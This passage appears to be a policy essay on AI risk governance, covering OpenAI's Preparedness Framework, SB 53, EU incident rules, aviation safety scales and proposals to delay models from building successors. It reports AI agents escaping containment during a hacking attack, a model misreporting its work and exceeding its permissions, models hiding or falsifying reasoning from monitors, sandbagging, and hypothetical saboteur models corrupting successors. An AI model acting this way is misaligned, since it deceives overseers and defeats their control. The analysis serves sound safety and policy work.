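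METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is less reassuring. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication and argued that the authorities could struggle to shut down copies scattered over many hidden groups of machines. Running the copies also gets cheaper each year, because a given level of ability needs fewer chips. If the model's weights were open, the agent would not have to steal them, and investigators would have to distinguish its copies from those that people run legitimately.

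OpenAI's own clean-up modestly supports the pessimistic view. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models. Six days later, according to the technical report, they found one more version still in use on the company's own systems, even though nobody was hiding it.

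## How company policies and laws divide the risks

Developers and lawmakers have written rules about which AI failures a developer must prevent before release and which it may deal with afterwards. OpenAI has been the most explicit about how it chooses. In its *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025), it promises to test its models for a few dangerous abilities and to build safeguards before releasing a model that has them. It leaves other risks to its ordinary rules and tests, or to what it learns after release.

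### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls the dangers it follows this closely "tracked categories". A risk has to meet all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which an AI ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
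- **Net new:** the same kind of attacker could not achieve the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

The last criterion closely matches the cost model, because there is no time to fix an instantaneous harm and no way to undo an irremediable one. In a footnote, OpenAI accepts that experience from past releases is useful for existing risks, but says that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

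The fixed date in "net new" also matters, because a comparison with 2021 shows increases that build up over several releases. Suppose that each new model makes an attack 20% easier than the last. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but after five releases the attack is about 2.5 times as easy as it was at the start. OpenAI weakened this protection with another clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the competitor had released such a model, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

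Three categories met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). OpenAI set two levels for each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an entirely new route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. In self-improvement, a High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

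Five other risks became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not routinely test for. They are nuclear and radiological weapons, long tasks carried out without human direction, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns it to the Model Spec, to limits on political campaigning with OpenAI's products, and to investigations of misuse, which can begin only after somebody has misused a model.

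### The first model at the Critical level

As Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical abilities, the framework's highest level. The company had only promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

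On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. Between those dates, OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter security. It also promised a revised framework, which had not appeared by early December. OpenAI described stronger safeguards during those weeks, so it may have technically kept its promise. But it was writing the rule for Critical models when it already had such a model, and it had a commercial reason to write a rule that Astra could meet.

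### A lower threshold, written for the law

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements. The policy covers any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. A disaster that killed 500 people would be well above this threshold but below the one in the older Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026).

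OpenAI's new policy covers smaller disasters than the old one, but a model has to be about as capable as before to reach the policy's upper tiers for hacking and biological weapons. Those tiers repeat the old High and Critical levels almost word for word.

The larger change is in the new policy's list of risks, which covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This makes some sense, because a test of one conversation can't show whether thousands of accounts are working together. But it leaves OpenAI's monitors to discover the first campaign after it has already begun.

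Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, sets a critical level for harmful manipulation, alongside levels for weapons, hacking, AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research. The policy had no formal threshold for hacking when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, although hacking was the ability that worried the company most that spring. Anthropic said the policy had not required that decision.

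### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

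SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is some protection against failures like the one in July. But the law doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company with a weak framework runs less risk of a fine.

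A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It includes catastrophic harm, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the deception rule could have applied. Lawyers could dispute even that, because the agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards reduced.

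The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, a developer has to decide before release whether the risks of hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control are acceptable, and give its reasons to the EU's AI Office. It also has to report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

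| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A quick report may help other organisations stop an attack that is still spreading, but it can't reverse a death. This may explain why security breaches come first in the order, even though most people would consider a death worse. The Code also covers a single death, which is far below California's threshold. If it had applied to Adam Raine's case, OpenAI might have had to report his death once it had good reason to suspect that ChatGPT had contributed.

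These deadlines do not shorten the detection delay, because they start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, and announced its involvement on 21 July. A five-day deadline would not have expired until 25 July.

### A power to block releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for binding checks before release. He wrote that Anthropic had earlier supported disclosure laws like SB 53 because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Rules written too soon might have missed the real risks, while disclosure would produce evidence for better rules later. He thought Mythos Preview's hacking ability showed that it was time for those rules.

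Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a computing power threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism. He also wanted the power limited to the four risks, so that officials could not use it to block a chatbot for flattering people.

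| Rule | Before release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Test for tracked abilities and build safeguards at the High level | Review safeguards that seem to be failing |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess systemic risks, reduce them and justify the release | Report within 2 to 15 days |
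| Amodei's proposal | Submit to outside tests, with a possible government veto | Report promptly |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, and for rules that governments tighten as they learn from experience. Applying iterative deployment to laws in this way suits reporting rules, which officials can easily revise, but is less suited to deciding which catastrophes to prevent.

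Amodei's proposal also has weaknesses. A limit based on computing power misses a model that reaches the same ability with less computing power. Anthropic can afford outside tests more easily than a small competitor could. And a veto over release would not have prevented the July attack, which began in an internal test. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety evidence earlier, before any leading model continues reinforcement learning. OpenAI would judge that evidence itself unless a regulator did.

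### How aviation grades its failures

Amodei modelled his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. Regulators there and in Europe ask how bad the effect of each system failure would be, then allow a lower probability for the worse ones:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly lower safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
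| Major: much lower safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The lowest figure, one in a billion per flight hour, is based on past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them to get the limit for each. They also do not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

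Under this scale, manufacturers cannot ignore any failure that affects safety, however minor. The scale covers both a faulty reading light and a faulty rudder, though the manufacturer does far more work on the rudder. OpenAI applies its strictest process to three categories and has no comparable published scale for the rest.

AI developers couldn't simply copy the numbers. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had one conversation a week, and each conversation had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about 40 catastrophes a year on average. Developers also can't calculate a probability that small. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

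Aviation regulators have a similar problem with ordinary software. They require more checking where an error would do more harm, and they don't try to estimate the probability of programming errors. Under the industry's main standard, software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects has to meet 26. AI developers could also match the amount of checking to the potential harm without being able to calculate the probability of a failure.

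A graded scale still fails if the maker rates a danger too low. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system as "major" and let the system rely on one sensor at a time. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after the second crash.

### Dangers that are hard to measure

OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, because a threshold nobody can test for will never trigger a safeguard. But a risk that is hard to test for can still be severe. Nuclear weapons could easily meet the definition of severe harm, yet OpenAI left them in a research category, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk without access to it. This exclusion is less worrying than it sounds, since building a weapon also requires nuclear material, which a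 chatbot cannot supply.

The July attack is a better reason for concern. Hacking was a tracked category, but the agents also worked for days without human direction and got around the controls meant to contain them, and both of those abilities were in research categories. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the research model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A policy that relies on measurement can therefore fail even for a tracked danger if staff underestimate a model and relax their precautions as a result.

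OpenAI has a sensible rule for sandbagging, one of its research categories. If a model may be sandbagging and staff can't get its real performance out of it, they must assume a cautious upper limit on its ability. The company could treat other unmeasured dangers the same way, as it and Anthropic did in 2025 when they could not rule out biological risks. Poor tests would then be a reason for more protection, which would give developers an incentive to improve the tests.

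The word "plausible" may also exclude some dangers, because OpenAI has to describe how a harm would happen before it tracks the risk. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended having a category for "unknown unknowns", which does not depend on identifying a threat first. Tests for such a category are hard to write, but a developer can still prepare for it with general measures, such as monitoring all its agents and limiting what they can access.

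### Slow and scattered harms

Both SB 53 and OpenAI's newer framework define a catastrophe by the harm done in a single incident. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a chatbot's answers lead to 12 deaths a week among users who are already suicidal. The total would pass 50 in the fifth week and 2,000 in a little over three years, but each death would be a separate incident, and none would come near either threshold.

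The Preparedness Framework does not require the harm to come from a single incident, but its other criteria would probably exclude these deaths too. People died by suicide before AI, so the outcome is not clearly net new. The harm also builds up gradually, which gives the developer time to correct the model before thousands have died. That is a fair reason to treat the risk differently from an epidemic, but only if someone is counting the deaths. Without a count, the harm may go unnoticed for longer than a sudden one would.

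Companies may still test for risks that these policies leave out. OpenAI, for example, tests new models' answers about self-harm. But it has not published a level of self-harm risk at which it would have to hold a model back, as it has for biological weapons. It could therefore release GPT-5.6 Sol without breaking its framework, even though the model did worse on the self-harm test. Lawmakers can also deal with a scattered harm by banning the product, as the EU did with apps that undress people in photographs.

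### Whether a longer list would protect people better

The most systematic criticism of the framework is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). It uses affordance analysis, a method for working out what an object lets people do. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry. The paper identifies which actions the framework only allows, which it encourages or requests, and which it demands.

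Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with a database that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI requests routine testing in only three categories and research in another three. The remaining 18 include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and excessive reliance on AI. They objected that an ability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or either instantaneous or irremediable. They also found that the framework requires no action, even on the risks it covers, because OpenAI's chief executive can reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

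The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI reorganised the committee without Altman in September 2024, so Coggins and colleagues were out of date when they wrote that he helped to lead it. Their broader point still holds, because the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it. SB 53 has since changed this slightly, as it makes it illegal for a large developer to break the safety framework it publishes under that law.

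The count of 21 neglected categories out of 24 is less convincing. It gives environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems the same weight as weapons, and many of the risks depend more on how society uses AI than on what one model can do. Coggins and colleagues themselves list other tests that OpenAI ran on its o3 and o4-mini models, including tests for bias, false statements and deception.

OpenAI replies that a short list protects people better. It says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other policies deal with lesser ones. Expert testers and computing power are limited, so a policy that tracked every risk could easily fail to guard against any of them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring the company introduced after the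 July attack adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A company could hardly pay that much for each of 24 categories.

That is a good argument for limiting the most expensive precautions to a short list of risks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose the right ones. It also has little bearing on cheap precautions. OpenAI could publish a limit for sycophancy or for bad answers about self-harm, and delay any model that exceeded it, for a small fraction of what it spends on testing for biological weapons.

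## The proposal to require public release before a model builds its successor

A company that decides a model is too risky for the public can still use it internally, and by autumn 2026 that use included building the next model. On 2 December, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had questioned how the July incident ended, proposed that no model should help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Critics of iterative deployment usually want developers to release models later, but Patel wanted public release to serve as a test for every model before it did anything more dangerous.

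### The halts of autumn 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some AI training that autumn after their models took unauthorised actions. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported Anthropic's pause on 1 September. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models later that month, after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without permission.

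On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay. But Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. Their account fits better with the company's plan to work instead on the safety of later, more capable models.

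OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. After the flattery episode of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release. This time it kept the promise, and its own tests found the problem before any customer did.

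In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some of those models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

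Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed several delays at his company. News reports differed on whether Anthropic had delayed a model's release or its training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay in release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to release in the headline and training in the text.

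*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so this delay applied to a model that did not exist yet. The delays are easy to confuse because Amodei's essay also mentions two others, without saying how long they would last. One was a pause in general release, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported correctly.

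| What Anthropic delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Anthropic still used the time to strengthen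 its defences, moving staff to security work and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### Amodei's waiting period

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. He described it as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build the next, without any person taking part or understanding the process. Amodei thought AI might soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

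He proposes a waiting period after a company trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. The company could not use the new model to improve future frontier models until the period ended. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

The wait delays research by less than its full length, because staff keep working with the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research goes 20% faster with the new model than with the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. These delays add up over many generations, and early delays also make later models arrive later.

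Lifland estimated the total effect with his organisation's forecasting model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
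|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These figures are medians or single runs of a very uncertain forecast. They come from one model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm them. Gould and Bostock pointed out that Amodei had earlier hoped to gain an extra year or two, and they concluded that his proposal would not achieve that. If they are right, the value of the waiting period depends mostly on what people learn about the new model during it.

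### Patel's amendment

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supported the waiting period but wanted the new model to be in public use during that time. His rule would apply to the whole industry. The 90 days would start only at release, so a company that never released a model could never use it to build another.

A week earlier, Brinton had made a similar proposal without a fixed period in *If it's not safe for the public*. Brinton argued that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research.

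Under Patel's rule, Anthropic, for example, could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, its public counterpart, was also available. Companies would not have to release every model, and Patel wanted them to make a model honest and build safeguards against its use for weapons and hacking before releasing it. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to speed up their own work while American companies waited.

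Patel considers recursive self-improvement the most dangerous thing people will ever do with AI, because a mistake in one model can carry over into every later one. He argues that public use is also dangerous, but less so, and that a sensible company takes the smaller risk first. He compares a company that withholds a model from the public while letting it build a successor to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby.

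Patel then argued that the rule would require little extra safety work, because the problems companies have to solve before public release are a subset of those they have to solve before trusting a model to build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the company can't rely on them to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data or leaving weaknesses in the software meant to contain it.

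He also expected companies to stop releasing their best models unless a law made them. Releasing a model takes filters, user interfaces, legal work and extra training for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps a company build the next model. Each release may also anger workers who fear for their jobs. The company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling access to its current model. Patel cited an estimate in a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

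### Unfit for the public but usable by staff

Hostile users are a counterexample to the subset claim, because a company must solve that problem before release but not before using a model for research. A public model has to resist strangers who keep trying new ways to get past its safeguards. Suppose that one person in a million would try to use a model to build a weapon. About 800 of 800 million users would then try, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing even one such person, before any vetting. An employee can still misuse a model, and a thief can steal an employee's account, but a company can watch 5,000 known people much more closely than 800 million strangers.

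Anthropic's delays fit this distinction. It paused general release because its filters against misuse were too weak, and limited internal use of a model because its monitoring and controls needed work. If every problem with release were also a problem with research, the weak filters alone would have been enough to stop internal use too.

The overlap between the two kinds of monitoring is also smaller than Patel suggests. A misuse filter looks for forbidden subjects, such as how to alter a virus, in a conversation with a person who may be lying. A sabotage monitor has to detect harmful changes that the model itself makes to code and data. A company could be bad at the first task and reasonably good at the second, so failing at the first is a warning about its general competence but doesn't prove that it will fail at the second.

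Patel's claim is much stronger for faults in the model's own behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and went beyond its permissions. A model with those faults might lose some of a customer's files, but if it trains other models, it could corrupt its successor and hide the evidence. A company that withholds a model because of misalignment therefore has no good reason to let it do AI research before correcting the fault. A company could adopt this narrower rule immediately, and the rule doesn't require a public release.

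Patel could reply that even if the subset claim is wrong, the extra work is worth requiring because it slows companies down. He did say that time spent preparing a release is good for humanity for this reason. But his rule would give companies a new motive to release too early. Each week spent improving a filter for biological weapons would delay the start of the 90 days and therefore the next model. Amodei's version doesn't create this pressure, since its clock runs whether or not the public has access. Patel's would be safer if an outside body had to approve the safeguards before the clock started. Amodei already wants governments to have the power to block releases and internal use.

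Release also gives the model to competitors, who can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers. Allowing the public version to refuse advanced AI research would reduce its use in research, but would do less to prevent training, because competitors' models can also learn from its answers to ordinary questions.

### What 90 quiet days would prove

Patel thought public use would help developers find and correct misalignment. Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, wrote that Patel's essay had substantially changed his mind, and agreed that companies should take the lower-stakes risk first. But he was less convinced that a period of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successor.

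His doubt is well founded, because ordinary use may never give a model the chance to interfere with a later model's training data or with monitoring software. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet or a website doesn't give the model access to either. A model that would interfere with those things, but do nothing else wrong, could behave perfectly for 90 days. Patel's exception for AI research makes this worse, because if the public version refuses such work, the public can't test how the model behaves when it builds a successor, which is the task the rule is about.

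The safeguards would often differ as well. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies had repeatedly not applied safeguards to the models they used internally. OpenAI's measurements after the July attack showed how much this can matter. Ninety days of good behavior by a model with safeguards is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave without them.

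A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the chance, before release, that the model would sabotage research. Let q be the chance that such a model would cause visible trouble during 90 days of public use. If a safe model never causes trouble, the chance that the model is a saboteur after a quiet period is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For a model that starts with a 10% chance of being a saboteur, the results are:

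| Chance that a saboteur causes visible trouble in public (q) | Chance that the model is a saboteur after 90 quiet days |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.9% |

The trial reduces the risk by about nine tenths if saboteurs usually reveal themselves in public. If they rarely do, it barely reduces the risk and may make the company more confident without good reason. Nobody knows how often saboteurs would reveal themselves. A careless model that oversteps its permissions everywhere is probably more likely to do so than one that hides its reasoning from its monitors, as some of the unreleased models reportedly do.

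Companies' current laboratory tests have serious weaknesses too. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. The public's requests are far more varied than any fixed test, so a model that has learned to pass the test may still show its faults in public use. The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra are good candidates for public discovery, because a user can see that an agent has bought something without asking or reported work it never did.

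Public use would therefore work best alongside tests that imitate AI research. A company could give the model copies of real research tasks, plant opportunities to tamper with a successor, and let outsiders watch. According to Johnson, by the end of November Anthropic had given the nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have. Evaluators with that access can study how a model behaves in the company's own research, which the public never sees.

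### What withholding a model costs

Keeping models from the public also has risks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on a blog linked to the AI Futures Project, tentatively recommended that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The post describes a hypothetical model that automates AI research inside a company and gives its successor harmful aims. The catastrophe might come only after the company releases the successor, but by then it would probably be too late to prevent. The successor could pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop its release, or escape. The company would also face pressure from competitors to release it. A check just before public release would come at the wrong point, for much the same reason that METR and Korzekwa gave.

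Delay also widens the gap between the models companies have and the ones everyone else knows about. Brinton estimated from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by about 5 points on an index of ability between late February and late September 2026, or 5.4 points counting the weeks when Fable was unavailable. While the gap is wide, governments and voters are reacting to weaker models than the ones companies are using. Outside safety researchers can't study the newest models, and a few people inside a company have abilities that nobody else has.

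The post also warns that a long delay can make the next public release a larger jump. This happens if the company skips the models it held back. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each 10 points better than the last on some scale. If it releases every model a year late, the public still sees steps of 10 points. If it releases nothing for a year and then releases only its newest model, the jump is 40 points. OpenAI's decision in September to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in favour of a more capable successor was a small example, since users would skip a step. Trager's point about small changes implies that experience with the previous model is less useful after a larger jump.

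A regular delay avoids the larger jump and gives defenders a permanent version of the head start that Anthropic tried to give them with Mythos Preview. The post accepts that this may be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term, but doubts that companies could keep to it, because it is expensive and takes discipline. If a company eventually gave in and released its newest model, society would be less prepared than if it had seen each step. Progress is also speeding up, so even a constant one-year delay would leave the public further and further behind in ability.

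The author concedes that delaying the release of the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces the risk from misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, since wider access also helps defenders and shows people what the risks are. Over a longer period, the author thinks delay is probably harmful. According to the post, attackers have more of an advantage in biology, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. In hacking, defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

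This concession deserves more weight than the post's tentative wording gives it, because a near-term epidemic could kill people, and no later benefit would bring them back. That risk is a good reason to let a developer postpone release while it fixes a filter for biological weapons, but it doesn't justify using the model for AI research in the meantime. In a footnote, the post, like Patel, favours public release before internal research for models that can do nearly all AI research. A company that needs six more months to make such a model safe for the public could follow that advice by also keeping it out of its own AI research for those six months.
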